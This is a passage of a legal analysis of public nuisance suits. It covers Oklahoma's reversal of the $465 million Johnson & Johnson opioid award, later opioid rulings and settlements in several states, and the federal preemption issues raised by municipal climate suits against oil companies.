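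The state had wanted much more money, for a plan that would have cost $12.6 billion over 20 years or $17.5 billion over 30, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Johnson & Johnson helped fuel opioid crisis in Oklahoma and must pay* (2019). Balkman acknowledged testimony that the plan would need at least 20 years to work, but he found too little evidence of its cost after the first year. Richard Ausness, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, asked in a report by Michigan Public (2019) why a company responsible for a long-term problem should pay for only one year. The state's lawyers argued that a judge who finds a nuisance must remove it completely.

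J&J also objected to how the award was calculated. Balkman gave it no credit for the $355 million from Purdue and Teva because he had found nobody else at fault, NonDoc's *Thad Balkman opioid trial* (2019) reported. A company with 3 percent of the market therefore owed the whole cost of the year. The state's outside lawyers could also take 25 percent of the first $100 million and 20 percent of the next $100 million in fees, leaving $45 million less for treatment.

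### A statute from 1910 and a century of cases

Both sides appealed. The state wanted 20 years of funding, which it now put at about $9.3 billion. On November 9, 2021, five justices voted to reverse, one dissented, and three took no part.

Justice Winchester, writing for the majority, relied less on the statute's words than on how Oklahoma courts had applied them. Over a hundred years, the courts had ruled that a leaking oil pipeline, quarry dust, gambling on dog races, an overgrown hedge and a house with forty cats were nuisances. Winchester sorted the cases into crimes and injuries to property, and concluded that selling a lawful product was neither. A 1909 case particularly weakened the state's argument, because the court had held that even illegal liquor advertising was not a nuisance.

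Justice James Edmondson, the dissenter, answered that the court had never refused to allow a public nuisance claim over goods, and that its silence proved nothing. He argued that the 1910 statute incorporated the common law of public nuisance, which did not always require a connection to land. A person could create a public nuisance by leaving a wagon in the street, for example. After fireworks injured someone on Madison Avenue on election night in 1902, a New York court held that a jury could treat the explosion as a public nuisance, although no regulation specifically banned it and nobody claimed damage to the avenue.

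Edmondson reads the statute to cover a company that makes false safety claims to sell its goods, if those claims harm public health and cost the public money. On this reading, the false claims are the unlawful act, and addiction is the injury to health.

His reading fits the words better. Winchester denied that he was limiting public nuisance to the use of land, but later cited "a clear national trend" toward that limit as a reason to reject the claim. The majority mentioned Balkman's finding of false marketing but never analyzed it. It repeatedly said, correctly, that opioids are lawful products, but the state was complaining about the deception used to sell them.

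### Whether nuisance would swallow product liability

The majority saw the state's public nuisance case as a failure-to-warn claim, which product liability law already covers. Winchester wrote that the state's central complaint was that J&J knew or should have known about the dangers of opioid abuse and had not warned of them.

The majority feared that nuisance would make product liability law pointless. A government suing for nuisance avoids the deadline for suing and much of what an injured customer must prove. Since lawyers can describe almost any harmful product as a public problem, they would plead nuisance whenever they expected to lose under product liability, and the limits set by legislatures and courts would protect nobody. The majority agreed with the federal judges who warned in 1993, when rejecting a North Dakota school district's claim over asbestos in ceiling plaster, that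 nuisance could devour tort law. Beck's (2022) commentary on the ruling, *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson*, likewise describes plaintiffs as having forced public nuisance into product cases since the 1990s.

Edmondson replied that the same wrong can support more than one kind of claim. Under the old common law, a traveler who fell over a log in the road could sue for either negligence or nuisance. Edmondson also pointed out that the majority had never said what product liability claim the attorney general could bring. The state had not taken the pills itself, and patients' suits over their own addiction would not repay its spending on treatment. If the state had no product liability claim, it could not use the remedy the majority was offering.

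Public nuisance could take over many of the largest product liability cases, though not the whole field, as the majority feared it would. A toaster that burns a single cook could not be a public nuisance, because the statute requires an effect on a community or a large group. A defect in a hundred thousand toasters might be one, at least if the maker had lied about it, and a state could then avoid rules that each burned cook would have to satisfy.

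### The public right and people who never bought the product

The majority's argument about public rights had three premises:

- A public right, as in Rhode Island, is a right to a shared resource such as air or water.
- People buy and use products individually, so the products harm them individually.
- A large number of private injuries does not add up to a public one.

The majority concluded from these that opioid addiction violated no public right, no matter how many people suffered from it. It also relied on the Illinois decision rejecting Chicago's suit against the gun industry. The Illinois judges had reasoned that if the public had a right to be free from other people's misuse of lawful products, governments could sue brewers and bars over drunk drivers.

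Leaded gasoline is a hard case for this argument. A driver buys it to stop the engine from knocking, and the lead goes into the air that everyone breathes, including people who have never owned a car. The majority lists air as a shared resource, so its definition of a public right would allow the claim, and its premise that products harm people individually would be false. The majority overlooked this when it listed car makers' liability for air pollution as an unwelcome result of the state's theory.

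Drunk driving is a harder example for the state, because many of the victims bought no alcohol and safe passage on a highway is one of the oldest public rights. A claim against every brewer would still be extravagant, but the better reason to reject it is that a brewer who sells beer honestly has done nothing unlawful.

Oklahoma had named public health as the right at stake. The majority accepted that diseased animals, sewage and polluted drinking water could injure public health, but said these conditions have no beneficial use, whereas opioids relieve pain. It should have compared them with the harm from opioids rather than with the drugs themselves, just as an oil leak has no beneficial use even though the pipeline does. Edmondson similarly asked whether J&J's deception had caused doctors to prescribe unsafely, not whether they could prescribe opioids safely.

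He offered two older comparisons. Officials had long used nuisance powers against epidemics, quarantining people as well as property, and under the Restatement's comments, the threat of giving smallpox to one person may be a public nuisance. The common law had also treated the public sale of diseased or adulterated food as a public nuisance.

Bad meat is a better comparison for prescription drugs than smallpox. Smallpox threatens strangers who stand near a patient, but meat and prescription drugs both reach people one buyer at a time. Selling bad meat still counted as an injury to the public. The majority could have replied that selling bad meat was illegal, but then the result would depend on whether the seller broke the law rather than on whether the customers shared a resource.

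### Control after the sale, and money as abatement

The majority also rejected the claim because J&J lacked control over the nuisance, a requirement that Rhode Island's court had applied to lead paint. J&J gave up control of its drugs when it sold them to wholesalers. Pharmacies, doctors and patients then made the decisions, under rules that J&J had not written. The state wanted J&J to remove the nuisance, but J&J could not do so without control of the drugs.

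Whether J&J had control depends on what it was supposed to control. It controlled its own marketing, which it designed to influence the doctors who prescribed the pills, though it did not control the pills in a patient's cabinet.

Suppose a chemical company tells a hundred water utilities that an additive is safe when it knows otherwise. The people who drink the water bought nothing from the company, and clean water is a public right even on the majority's definition. But the utilities control the water, so under the majority's rule the company that lied escapes the nuisance claim, while the utilities that believed it may not. That seems backward. (The rule would also work differently for a company that runs its product on its own computers, as many AI developers do, because it keeps control after a customer pays.)

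The majority was more convincing about J&J's share of the blame. The company accounted for 3 percent of opioid prescriptions but had been ordered to pay for harm from every manufacturer's opioids. Edmondson agreed that this was wrong.

The majority also said that the treatment plan was not abatement, because it stopped no act of J&J's and addiction would still exist after the company had paid. No Oklahoma court in a hundred years had let the state collect cash from a defendant and divide it among social, health and policing programs. Edmondson agreed that the state's evidence was designed for damages, not abatement, but he did not think the lack of anything to abate should defeat the claim. In the Madison Avenue case, the fireworks had already exploded when the injured person sued. Oklahoma also has a statute that preserves the right to damages for a nuisance after it has been removed.

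California's lead paint fund avoided much of this difficulty by paying only to prevent future harm. More than half of the money Balkman awarded would have gone to addiction treatment, mostly for people who were already ill. Treating them might well reduce a continuing problem, so calling it "abatement" is defensible, but treatment is still closer to compensation than replacing a lead-painted window is.

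### Liability without an end

Balkman had held J&J responsible for drugs that went on sale more than twenty years earlier. The majority objected that this shifted the wrong from a sale or an advertisement, which happens on a particular date, to the product's continuing presence in the market. A time limit for suing has no obvious start date if the wrong is continuous. Negligence and product liability claims in Oklahoma typically must be filed within two years, and the majority refused to let nuisance plaintiffs avoid that limit indefinitely.

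The two-year limit protects manufacturers less than this suggests, because the period normally starts with the injury, not the sale. If a heater sold in 1990 burns down a house tomorrow, the owner may still have time to sue, except in places with a separate cutoff that runs from the sale. Makers of durable goods therefore already face claims over very old products. Nuisance law also allows claims for money over old injuries, such as the addiction of somebody whose own right to sue expired long ago.

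Courts sometimes accept liability for conduct that began decades ago because the hazard is still causing new harm and somebody can stop it. Oklahoma's highest court has treated water pollution from a waste site as a public nuisance, and few people would want the owner of a leaking landfill to escape liability because the leak began forty years ago. Lead paint is similar, since it can poison children born decades after the sale. But patients swallow opioids within weeks or months of buying them, and the addiction that remains is more like an injury than a continuing source of new harm. The objection to such long-lasting liability therefore has more force against Oklahoma's claim than against a lead paint suit.

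A court can also set an end date for liability without rejecting the whole claim, as California's judges did when they excluded houses built after 1950. Edmondson would have counted only the years when J&J sold opioids in Oklahoma while marketing them deceptively.

The majority worried about the range of defendants as well as the length of time. Winchester asked why, if J&J could be liable, sugar producers and fast-food companies should not be liable for obesity, or alcohol makers for psychological harm. Edmondson answered that the statute requires an unlawful act or a neglected duty. A company that sells sugar honestly has done neither. But he also accepted earlier Oklahoma cases that extended "unlawful" to unreasonable conduct, and a jury might well think it unreasonable to advertise very large sodas to children. His limit is reliable only if judges require deception or some other clear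 wrong.

### Leaving opioids to the legislature

Finally, the majority argued that elected officials were better placed than courts to make opioid policy, which must weigh relief for people in pain against the risk of addiction. The court's earlier nuisance cases had addressed "discrete, localized problems, not policy problems". Oklahoma's legislature had already required pharmacies to report prescriptions of controlled drugs to a central database, so that doctors could check what a patient had obtained elsewhere. Balkman, by contrast, had funded 21 government programs by court order.

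Justice Kuehn agreed with the majority but wrote separately to argue that Oklahoma's public nuisance law was not a tort. Kuehn thought that companies could not have anticipated the state's reading of the statute and that imposing it on them would deny them due process. Kuehn suggested that the legislature reexamine the law.

In October 2019, Oklahoma's governor and legislative leaders filed a brief supporting more than one year of funding. They argued that Balkman, having found a nuisance, was responsible for ending it and should not leave taxpayers with the bill. According to NonDoc, the programs could have cost the state more than $400 million a year once J&J's money ran out. The brief did not have the force of a statute, and these officials had an obvious interest in making someone else pay. Still, it is odd to defer to lawmakers by refusing what their leaders had requested, especially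 when the legislature had defined public nuisance broadly and never narrowed the definition.

Deference makes more sense on spending than on fault. Judges regularly decide whether a company misled its customers, but they have no special skill in dividing several hundred million dollars among newborn care, addiction clinics and police investigations.

### What Edmondson would have sent back

All six justices agreed that the $465 million award could not stand, including Edmondson, whose dissent begins by rejecting both Balkman's judgment and the majority's analysis. But OPB's *Oklahoma court overturns $465M opioid ruling against Johnson & Johnson* (2021) reported that he would have upheld the verdict and returned the case to the trial court.

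Edmondson wanted the case decided again, based only on what J&J had done in Oklahoma or directed at Oklahoma's doctors. Balkman had considered the company's conduct across the United States and made no findings connecting the cost of treating addiction to the drugs J&J had deceptively marketed. Because Edmondson regarded the money as damages, he thought J&J should have had a jury trial.

He was less clear about what that jury would decide. Early in the dissent, he wanted it to decide whether J&J had helped create a public nuisance and, if so, what damages the company owed. At the end, he wanted only for the trial court to recalculate the damages from J&J's market share during its years of deceptive marketing.

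Either way, the state would have lost much of the advantage of a nuisance claim, because it would have faced a jury and could not have made J&J pay for harm from other companies' opioids. If the 3 percent market share from the trial applied, J&J's part of the $465 million in abatement costs for one year would be about $14 million.

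## Other opioid rulings and what explains the split

Thousands of state and local governments sued opioid companies, and most of them settled before trial, according to Newsday. Governments won some of the few cases that courts decided and lost others. A California judge announced a decision for J&J and three other manufacturers on November 1, 2021, eight days before Oklahoma's supreme court ruled for J&J. By the end of that year, juries in Ohio and New York had found for governments.

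### Two California judges and a New York jury

Santa Clara, Los Angeles and Orange counties and the city of Oakland sued J&J, Teva, Endo and Allergan over their marketing of opioids. Judge Peter Wilson heard the case in Orange County without a jury. The law favored the plaintiffs because California's lead-paint ruling lets a court hold a company liable for knowingly promoting a dangerous use of its product.

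The plaintiffs lost on the evidence. Many opioid prescriptions are medically appropriate, and some patients become addicted even when their doctors prescribe properly. Wilson would not count the harm from those prescriptions. The plaintiffs had shown that prescribing rose steeply, but not how many of the extra prescriptions were inappropriate or how many of those resulted from misleading marketing.

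Nine months later a federal judge, Charles Breyer, applied the same California law and held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable in San Francisco. Pharmacists must check that a prescription for a controlled drug has a legitimate medical purpose, so the city could point to particular prescriptions with obvious warning signs. Breyer found that Walgreens had filled hundreds of thousands of such prescriptions without adequate checks. The company settled for about $230 million in 2023, before he decided how much it owed.

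In New York, the state and two Long Island counties sued companies along the whole supply chain. Most settled before the verdict, which left Teva as the main defendant. On December 30, 2021, the jury found Teva liable for a public nuisance. In 2022, Teva agreed to pay up to $523 million instead of going through a second trial over how much it owed. No appeals court reviewed the verdict, and jurors do not give reasons, so we know little about which argument persuaded them.

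### Ohio and the word "also"

Lake and Trumbull counties, outside Cleveland, accused CVS, Walgreens and Walmart of filling opioid prescriptions without controls to stop illicit ones. A federal jury agreed in November 2021. In 2022 the trial judge, Dan Polster, ordered the chains to pay $650 million over 15 years for abatement.

The chains argued on appeal that Ohio's legislature had abolished the claim. The federal appeals court certified the question, meaning it asked the Ohio Supreme Court to interpret the state's law. That court agreed with the chains in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (Deters, 2024).

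The answer resulted from a long disagreement between that court and the legislature. Ohio passed a product liability statute in 1988. The court held in 1997 that a judge-made claim for negligent design had survived the statute, and in 2002 it let Cincinnati sue gun makers for public nuisance. The legislature then abolished all judge-made product liability claims. It later added to the statute that a product liability claim "also includes any public nuisance claim" over the making, marketing or sale of a product.

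The counties argued that the new sentence only gave an example of the claims the statute already covered, those for compensatory damages, and so did not bar their request for abatement. Deters replied that this reading would make the word "also" meaningless. Two of the seven justices would have let claims for abatement continue.

The majority had the better reading of the statute. The legislature had recorded its intention to abolish such claims "regardless of how the claim is described". The result is still harsh, because the statute classifies a county's nuisance suit as a product liability claim only to abolish it, and gives the county nothing in return. A lawyer for the counties called the decision "devastating", according to ABC News' *Ohio Supreme Court sides with pharmacies in appeal*. The decision left the $650 million order without a legal basis when the case returned to the Sixth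 Circuit in 2025.

### West Virginia: the same judge rules twice

Huntington and the surrounding Cabell County sued AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), Cardinal Health and McKesson, which together distribute about 90 percent of the country's prescription opioids. By 2017 more than a tenth of the area's nearly 150,000 residents were or had been addicted. The city and county asked for about $2.5 billion for a 15-year prevention and treatment plan.

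Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors in July 2022, after a trial with 70 witnesses. He held that West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover the sale of products. As alternative grounds, he found that the companies had substantially complied with federal drug law, that the acts of doctors, pharmacists and people who diverted the pills had broken the chain of causation, and that a plan to treat addiction was not abatement.

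No West Virginia appeals court had decided whether nuisance law covered opioids, so the federal Fourth Circuit certified that question to the state's highest court. On May 12, 2025, three of the five judges declined to answer because the parties still disputed the facts, according to the law firm Dechert. The other two would have answered yes.

The Fourth Circuit therefore had to predict what the state court would say. In *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (Keenan, 2025), its three-judge panel unanimously set aside Faber's judgment. The judges saw nothing in West Virginia's broad definition of public nuisance that excluded products. They also held that abatement could include paying to repair harmful conditions, and asked how anyone could end such widespread harm without spending money.

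Their most important correction was to Faber's reading of the federal Controlled Substances Act. He had thought that distributors only needed to avoid supplying pharmacies that were essentially part of the illegal market. Keenan held that distributors had to examine individual orders and report those of unusual size, pattern or frequency to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

The distributors' records looked much worse under that standard. Each company set a monthly limit on what a pharmacy could order, but often raised it when the pharmacy came close. One Cabell County pharmacy exceeded AmerisourceBergen's limit 775 times between 2007 and 2011, and the company reported 16 of those orders as suspicious. Some McKesson employees described their company's increases as "almost automatic". An expert testified that the top 1 percent of the county's prescribers accounted for more than 40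 percent of the doses in a given year, and that the distributors had access to data that would have identified those prescribers.

The appeals court told Faber to reconsider causation with this evidence in mind. Under West Virginia law, someone else's act does not excuse a careless company if the company could have foreseen it. A distributor that keeps raising a pharmacy's limit can foresee that some of the pills will be diverted to illegal use.

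On November 19, 2026, Faber ruled for the distributors again (Dickerson, *Faber again rules for distributors in Huntington, Cabell opioid case*, 2026). This time he found that the city and county had not proved that the companies' pills created a public nuisance (Beck, *Cabell lawyers didn't prove opioid flood was a 'public nuisance,' judge rules*, 2026).

### Maryland rejects the claim, and Baltimore loses its award

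Anne Arundel County, Maryland, sued pharmacies and pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug plans for insurers and manage the lists of drugs those plans cover. It alleged that the benefit managers took payments from opioid makers in return for preferred places on those lists, with few limits on approval. A federal court asked the Supreme Court of Maryland whether this could be a public nuisance. In March 2026, all seven justices agreed that it could not, in an opinion by Booth, *Express Scripts, Inc. v. Anne Arundel County, Maryland*.

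Booth rejected the companies' argument that a public nuisance must involve land. But the majority shared the Oklahoma court's worry about suits against fast-food chains. It also found no public right, partly because opioids "do not cause harm to everyone who consumes them".

That reasoning would also rule out accepted public nuisances. Polluted air does not make everyone who breathes it ill, and a ditch across a highway injures only the riders who fall into it. These nuisances are public because everyone who breathes the air or uses the road is exposed to the danger. The majority could have made the better argument that most residents of Anne Arundel County were never exposed to opioids in that way.

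The majority would have refused the claim even if there were a public right, because state and federal agencies regulate opioids from the factory to the patient. It applied this reasoning to illegal as well as legal conduct, because it thought agencies should decide first whether a company broke the rules. In West Virginia, the Fourth Circuit had instead used the same federal statute as the standard for judging whether the distributors had acted unreasonably.

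The Restatement (Second) fits the Fourth Circuit's approach better. Under the comment that Booth quoted, courts should be slow to condemn an activity "if it complies with the regulations". The Maryland majority extended that caution to companies accused of violating regulations.

Justice Killough agreed with the result but thought the rule was too broad. He imagined a licensed company that sold an approved ingredient for school lunches and knew of evidence, unknown to the regulator, that the ingredient was toxic. The majority's reasoning might protect that company, even though every child who ate the lunch would be exposed. Justice Watts thought the majority should have let the legislature define a public right, since it was leaving everything else to that body.

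Because of the ruling, Baltimore soon lost its own victory. In 2024 a jury had awarded the city $266 million against McKesson and Cencora. The trial judge, Lawrence Fletcher-Hill, cut the damages to about $52 million. As the Baltimore City Circuit Court's *MCC Baltimore v. Purdue Pharma L.P* (2025) explains, the jury's award held the two distributors responsible for 97 percent of the harm from the city's epidemic, but the evidence supported just under 20 percent at most. Money for abatement brought the total to $152 million. The city had requested $5 billion for abatement alone, according to The Baltimore Banner.

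In April 2026 the state's high court vacated the award and returned the case to the trial court (The Daily Record, *$152M Baltimore opioid verdict vacated by MD Supreme Court*, 2026). Andre Davis, a former federal judge and Baltimore city solicitor, told The Daily Record (2026) that the Maryland rulings did not entirely bar nuisance claims, but that they would need "a very careful case-by-case analysis".

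| Case | Defendants | Who decided | Result | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange County, California | Four manufacturers | State judge | Companies won, 2021 | No proof that marketing caused improper prescriptions |
| New York | Teva, a manufacturer | State jury | Liable, 2021; settled | Jury gave no reasons |
| San Francisco | Walgreens | Federal judge | Liable, 2022; settled | Pharmacists filled suspicious prescriptions without adequate checks |
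| Lake and Trumbull counties, Ohio | Three pharmacy chains | Federal jury; judge set the amount | $650 million order, 2022; state high court rejected the claim, 2024 | Product liability statute |
| Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia | Three distributors | Federal judge | Companies won, 2022; vacated, 2025; companies won again, 2026 | In 2026, failure to prove a nuisance |
| Anne Arundel County, Maryland | Pharmacies and benefit managers | State high court | Claim rejected, 2026 | No public right; heavy regulation |
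| Baltimore | Two distributors | State jury; judge cut the award | $266 million, 2024; cut to $152 million, 2025; vacated, 2026 | The Anne Arundel ruling |

### Four possible explanations

Differences in statutory wording fully explain the Ohio ruling but explain little about the other cases. Judges Wilson and Breyer applied the same California law and reached opposite results. Oklahoma's statute is close to California's, but the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to apply it to opioids. Maryland and West Virginia both rely on judge-made law, and judges have disagreed about whether it covers opioids.

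Statutes can also help governments. Maryland's legislature has made some conduct by the gun industry a public nuisance. After the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge, it did the same for shipping companies and other carriers whose damage closes public infrastructure. Both laws let governments recover damages, which Maryland's courts had never allowed under judge-made nuisance law.

A defendant's place in the supply chain does not reliably predict the outcome. Manufacturers won in Orange County and lost in New York. Distributors won twice before Judge Faber but lost to a Baltimore jury. Pharmacies lost both their trials, in San Francisco and Ohio, but then won in the Ohio and Maryland high courts.

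Still, the pharmacies' role probably helps explain why they did badly at trial. A pharmacist sees the prescription, often knows something about the doctor, and can refuse to dispense the pills. A manufacturer's false advertisement causes harm only if it influences a doctor who then prescribes badly. This difference matters mainly because it affects what a government can prove.

Proof of causation best explains the trial results. It accounts for the two California cases, where the law was the same but San Francisco could identify suspicious prescriptions and the Orange County plaintiffs could not. It also fits West Virginia, at least on the surface, because the city and county still failed to convince Faber after the Fourth Circuit removed his main legal objections.

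But judges and juries may also differ in how much proof they demand. Governments won all three jury trials in the table, while judges sitting alone ruled twice for each side, counting Oklahoma's trial. Seven trials are too few to establish a pattern, and governments may have chosen juries where they had their strongest evidence. Still, the Baltimore verdict suggests that jurors can be lenient about causation, since that jury blamed two distributors for almost all of the harm.

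Ohio's high court based its opioid ruling on a state statute. In Oklahoma and Maryland, the judges thought that legislatures should set opioid policy, and this affected how they read everything else, including what counted as a public right. Faber had expressed a similar view in 2022, when he warned that a nuisance claim over opioids would invite suits over any product with a known risk. Causation does not explain the three rulings, because none of the courts decided its case on that ground.

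This last explanation is hard to test, because outsiders mostly infer a judge's view of the courts' role from the rulings they want to explain. Killough's opinion provides some independent evidence. He was willing to let judges develop nuisance law and did not think regulation should block a claim. He still rejected Anne Arundel County's complaint because the harm was too indirect, so a judge's view of the courts' role cannot be the whole explanation.

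The most convincing account combines the last two explanations. Governments win at trial when they can connect a company's own misconduct to particular pills, and then risk losing everything on appeal if the state's highest court thinks the subject belongs to lawmakers. By the spring of 2026, the high courts of Oklahoma, Ohio, Maine and Maryland had rejected opioid nuisance claims, and none had upheld one. (Maine's case was different, since private hospitals brought it and failed the special injury rule.)

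### What $50 billion in settlements shows

The companies still agreed to nationwide settlements that could be worth more than $50 billion, according to Newsday. The largest, for up to $26 billion, covers J&J and the three distributors.

The timing suggests the companies wanted to avoid the risk of trial, whatever they thought of the law. J&J and the distributors went ahead with their settlement in February 2022, three months after the manufacturers' victories in Oklahoma and Orange County. CVS, Walgreens and Walmart announced national settlements worth nearly $14 billion in November 2022, three months after the Ohio order and the San Francisco ruling.

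A company can sensibly settle claims that it expects to defeat. Suppose 3,000 governments sue it and it expects to win 95 percent of the trials. It would still expect to lose 150, and at $100 million each it would owe $15 billion, plus legal fees. Two pharmacy benefit managers complained that the Ohio federal judge overseeing many of the opioid suits was forcing them to "settle for enormous sums or litigate for years hundreds of cases", as quoted in Law360's *PBMs Hammer Opioid Judge In Last-Ditch Gambit At 6th Circ*. The appeals court later ruled that the judge had "clearly abused" his authority by allowing hundreds of new cases at once, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Blocks 100s Of Opioid MDL Cases Targeting PBMs*.

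The $50 billion price also suggests a large discount for the governments' chance of losing. It comes to about $150 per US resident, while the plan for Huntington and Cabell County would have cost about $17,000 per resident. Few places suffered as badly as Huntington, but that can explain only part of the gap. Cardinal Health and McKesson have settled with the city and county for $38 million (West Virginia Public Broadcasting, *Huntington, Cabell Settle Opioid Lawsuit With 2 Distributors*, 2026), about 1.5 percent of what the plan would have cost.

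The settlements show that the claims had some legal strength, because defendants would not pay billions to end suits that were certain to fail. But they do not show how much of that strength came from public nuisance, since many governments also sued for fraud or under consumer protection laws, and the settlements ended those claims too.

Baltimore's experience shows why governments also settled. The city stayed out of the national deals and collected about $400 million by settling with other companies before its trial against McKesson and Cencora. It keeps that money but has lost, at least for now, the award it won at trial.

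### How governments have spent the money

The $26 billion agreement requires governments to spend at least 85 percent of the money on dealing with the opioid crisis. Its negotiators wanted to avoid a repeat of the tobacco settlements, whose money many states had used to cover budget shortfalls.

The partial dissent in Deters describes some of the spending in Ohio. Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, built and funded treatment facilities. Other counties paid for needle exchanges, drug courts, peer counseling and naloxone, which reverses overdoses. This account comes from a brief by the counties' association, which wanted to persuade the court that the money was for abatement rather than compensation, so the brief probably features the best examples.

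New Jersey's state comptroller found that the township of Irvington had spent more than $600,000 of its opioid money on two concerts. Nobody has a complete national account, partly because the main agreements require public reporting only of money that governments spend on things other than the opioid crisis. Some states publish much more, but in others residents cannot easily find out what their county bought.

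## Climate suits: a nuisance that crosses every border

Judges who rejected lead paint and opioid claims often said that the companies had injured many individuals but no public right. Climate suits mostly avoid that objection, since even the courts of Rhode Island and Oklahoma count air as a shared resource. The difficulty for these suits is that nearly everyone on Earth has emitted greenhouse gases, which mix in the atmosphere until nobody can tell where they came from. A city that sues over them under its own state's law is asking a court to use that law to decide who pays for conduct all over the world. American courts disagree about whether state law can be used this way.

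### The federal claims

The early climate plaintiffs relied on federal law. Eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued the five largest emitters of carbon dioxide in the United States for public nuisance. They wanted a judge to cap each company's emissions and then lower the cap every year for at least a decade.

Federal nuisance claims are unusual because, since 1938, federal courts have left most judge-made law to the states. They kept a few subjects for themselves, including pollution that crosses state lines. The Supreme Court of Maryland traces the history in *Mayor & City Council of Baltimore v. B.P. P.L.C.* (Booth, 2026), the ruling that ended Baltimore's climate suit. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Illinois sue Milwaukee under federal nuisance law for putting sewage into Lake Michigan, but the justices warned that Congress might replace that law with a statute. Congress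 passed the Clean Water Act within months, and in 1981 the US Supreme Court held that the Act had replaced the federal nuisance law behind Illinois's claim.

The climate plaintiffs lost for the same reason. In American Electric Power v. Connecticut (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced federal nuisance law on carbon dioxide from power plants, because the act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limit those emissions. The court also thought the EPA was better suited than judges to set the limits, because this requires weighing the harm from emissions against the country's need for energy, and judges have no staff of scientists and economists to help.

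Kivalina, a small Alaskan city damaged by rising seas and erosion, instead sought money from oil, energy and utility companies under federal nuisance law. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 2012, reasoning that a statute replaces the whole claim, whatever remedy the plaintiff wants. That follows from the earlier cases, but it left Kivalina without compensation, since the EPA's power to limit a power plant's emissions does not pay for protections such as a sea wall.

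### Displacement and preemption

The 2011 decision left open whether plaintiffs could sue under state law. The answer depends on two doctrines, displacement, in which a federal statute replaces federal judge-made law, and preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Courts find displacement readily, because federal judges were only filling a gap until Congress acted. They are normally slower to find preemption, because states have their own lawmaking powers.

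A paper mill in New York discharged waste into Lake Champlain, just short of the Vermont line, and Vermont landowners sued under Vermont nuisance law. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that federal law preempted that claim but allowed them to sue under New York law. Otherwise, a mill that complied with its permit might still face a different and rather vague standard from every state its waste reached. Several federal appeals courts have since applied the same rule under the Clean Air Act.

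Courts that dismiss climate suits apply these precedents in four steps:

1. Pollution that crosses state lines has long been a subject for federal judge-made law, which leaves no room for the law of the state that suffers the harm.
2. The Clean Air Act displaced that federal law, so the plaintiff has no federal nuisance claim either.
3. State law can return only as far as the act allows, and the act allows claims only under the law of the state where the pollution starts.
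4. The act does not cover emissions abroad, but judges should not invent a federal claim over them, because that would interfere with foreign policy.

New York City lost this way in 2021, after suing five oil companies under state law for the cost of protecting itself from climate change. The city argued that once the Clean Air Act had displaced federal judge-made law, only the act itself could bar state-law claims. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, answered that states do not gain power over a national problem just because Congress has replaced a judge-made federal rule with a statute.

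Colorado's supreme court took the city's side of that argument in 2025, voting 5 to 2 to let a suit by the city and county of Boulder go ahead. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, the majority held that federal judge-made law on air pollution no longer exists and so cannot preempt the suit. Only the Clean Air Act could, and the majority found that the suit did not conflict with it.

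Colorado has the better argument on the third step. The result in New York is odd, because the city lost its federal claim on the ground that Congress had passed a statute, and then lost its state claim on the ground that federal judges had once made law on the subject. The US Supreme Court had also said in 2011 that whether state suits survived would depend on the preemptive effect of the statute. But this isn't enough for Boulder. Even a court that looks only at the statute has to deal with the paper mill case, which forbids a state to apply its nuisance law to a polluter in another state, so Boulder also has to show that it is not suing over pollution.

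### Why cities accuse oil companies of deception

The newer complaints emphasize advertising because the Clean Air Act regulates emissions from smokestacks and tailpipes but not what a company tells its customers, and states have long policed fraud. Honolulu, Boulder and Baltimore all accuse oil companies of knowing for decades that their products would warm the planet and of misleading the public about it.

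Hawaii's supreme court accepted this account of Honolulu's suit in 2023 and refused to dismiss the case. The US Supreme Court declined to review that decision in 2025. The Colorado majority likewise thought Boulder was seeking damages from companies that produce and sell fuel, not trying to make a polluter stop. It expressed no opinion on whether Boulder would win.

Deception also gives plaintiffs a wrongful act to sue over, since selling gasoline is legal. A suit over the sale alone would face the objection that defeated Oklahoma's opioid case. A company that knowingly misleads its customers looks more like the California paint makers, who had to pay because they promoted a use they knew was dangerous.

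Boulder's case shows why plaintiffs still bring nuisance claims instead of suing only for false advertising. In 2024 the trial judge dismissed the consumer protection claim, partly because the advertisements were more than four years old when Boulder sued. The nuisance claim survived because the alleged wrong was continuing.

Baltimore's complaint, filed in 2018 against 26 companies, includes claims for both public nuisance and failure to warn. For nuisance, the city would have to prove that the companies helped create conditions that interfere substantially and unreasonably with public rights, and that the harm outweighs any benefit. The interference is the flooding and heat waves, and the city alleges that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in causing them. On that theory, the city does not have to identify any particular driver misled by an advertisement.

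For failure to warn, the city would need to establish a duty to warn and then prove causation, which would be very hard. It would have to show that people would have read a climate warning and burned less fuel because of it, even though many drivers who know about climate change still drive to work. It would also have to show that the reduction would have been large enough for the water in Baltimore's harbor to be lower today.

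### Maryland rejects both counts

The Supreme Court of Maryland dismissed Baltimore's suit on March 24, 2026, along with similar suits by Annapolis and Anne Arundel County. Justice Booth, who had written the opioid opinion released the day before, followed the Second Circuit. Five of the seven justices held that federal law barred the claims.

Booth thought the case was about emissions rather than deception. In its complaint, Baltimore said it did not want to hold the companies liable for their direct emissions, but it used the word "emissions" 115 times. Booth reasoned that deception mattered to the city only because it led people to burn more fuel, and that the injuries all came from the burning. Booth added that seeking damages instead of an injunction changed nothing, because a large enough award makes a company change its conduct just as an order would.

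Justices Watts and Killough disagreed about preemption. In a partial dissent, Killough regarded this as a fraud case and objected that the majority had decided "the case [the d]efendants described", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Maryland Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal of Municipal Climate Litigation Against Energy Companies*.

The majority also held that the claims would fail even without preemption. On nuisance, it mostly reapplied its opioid ruling, this time assuming for the sake of argument that there is a public right to be free from the effects of climate change. It added that no local government in Maryland had authority to abate conduct far outside its borders.

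On failure to warn, the majority held that Baltimore was asking for "a duty to warn the entire human race". It relied on earlier cases that refused to recognize duties to an indefinite class of people. In one, a driver taking insulin drugs had a debilitating episode at the wheel and killed another motorist. The court held that the drugs' manufacturer owed that motorist no duty.

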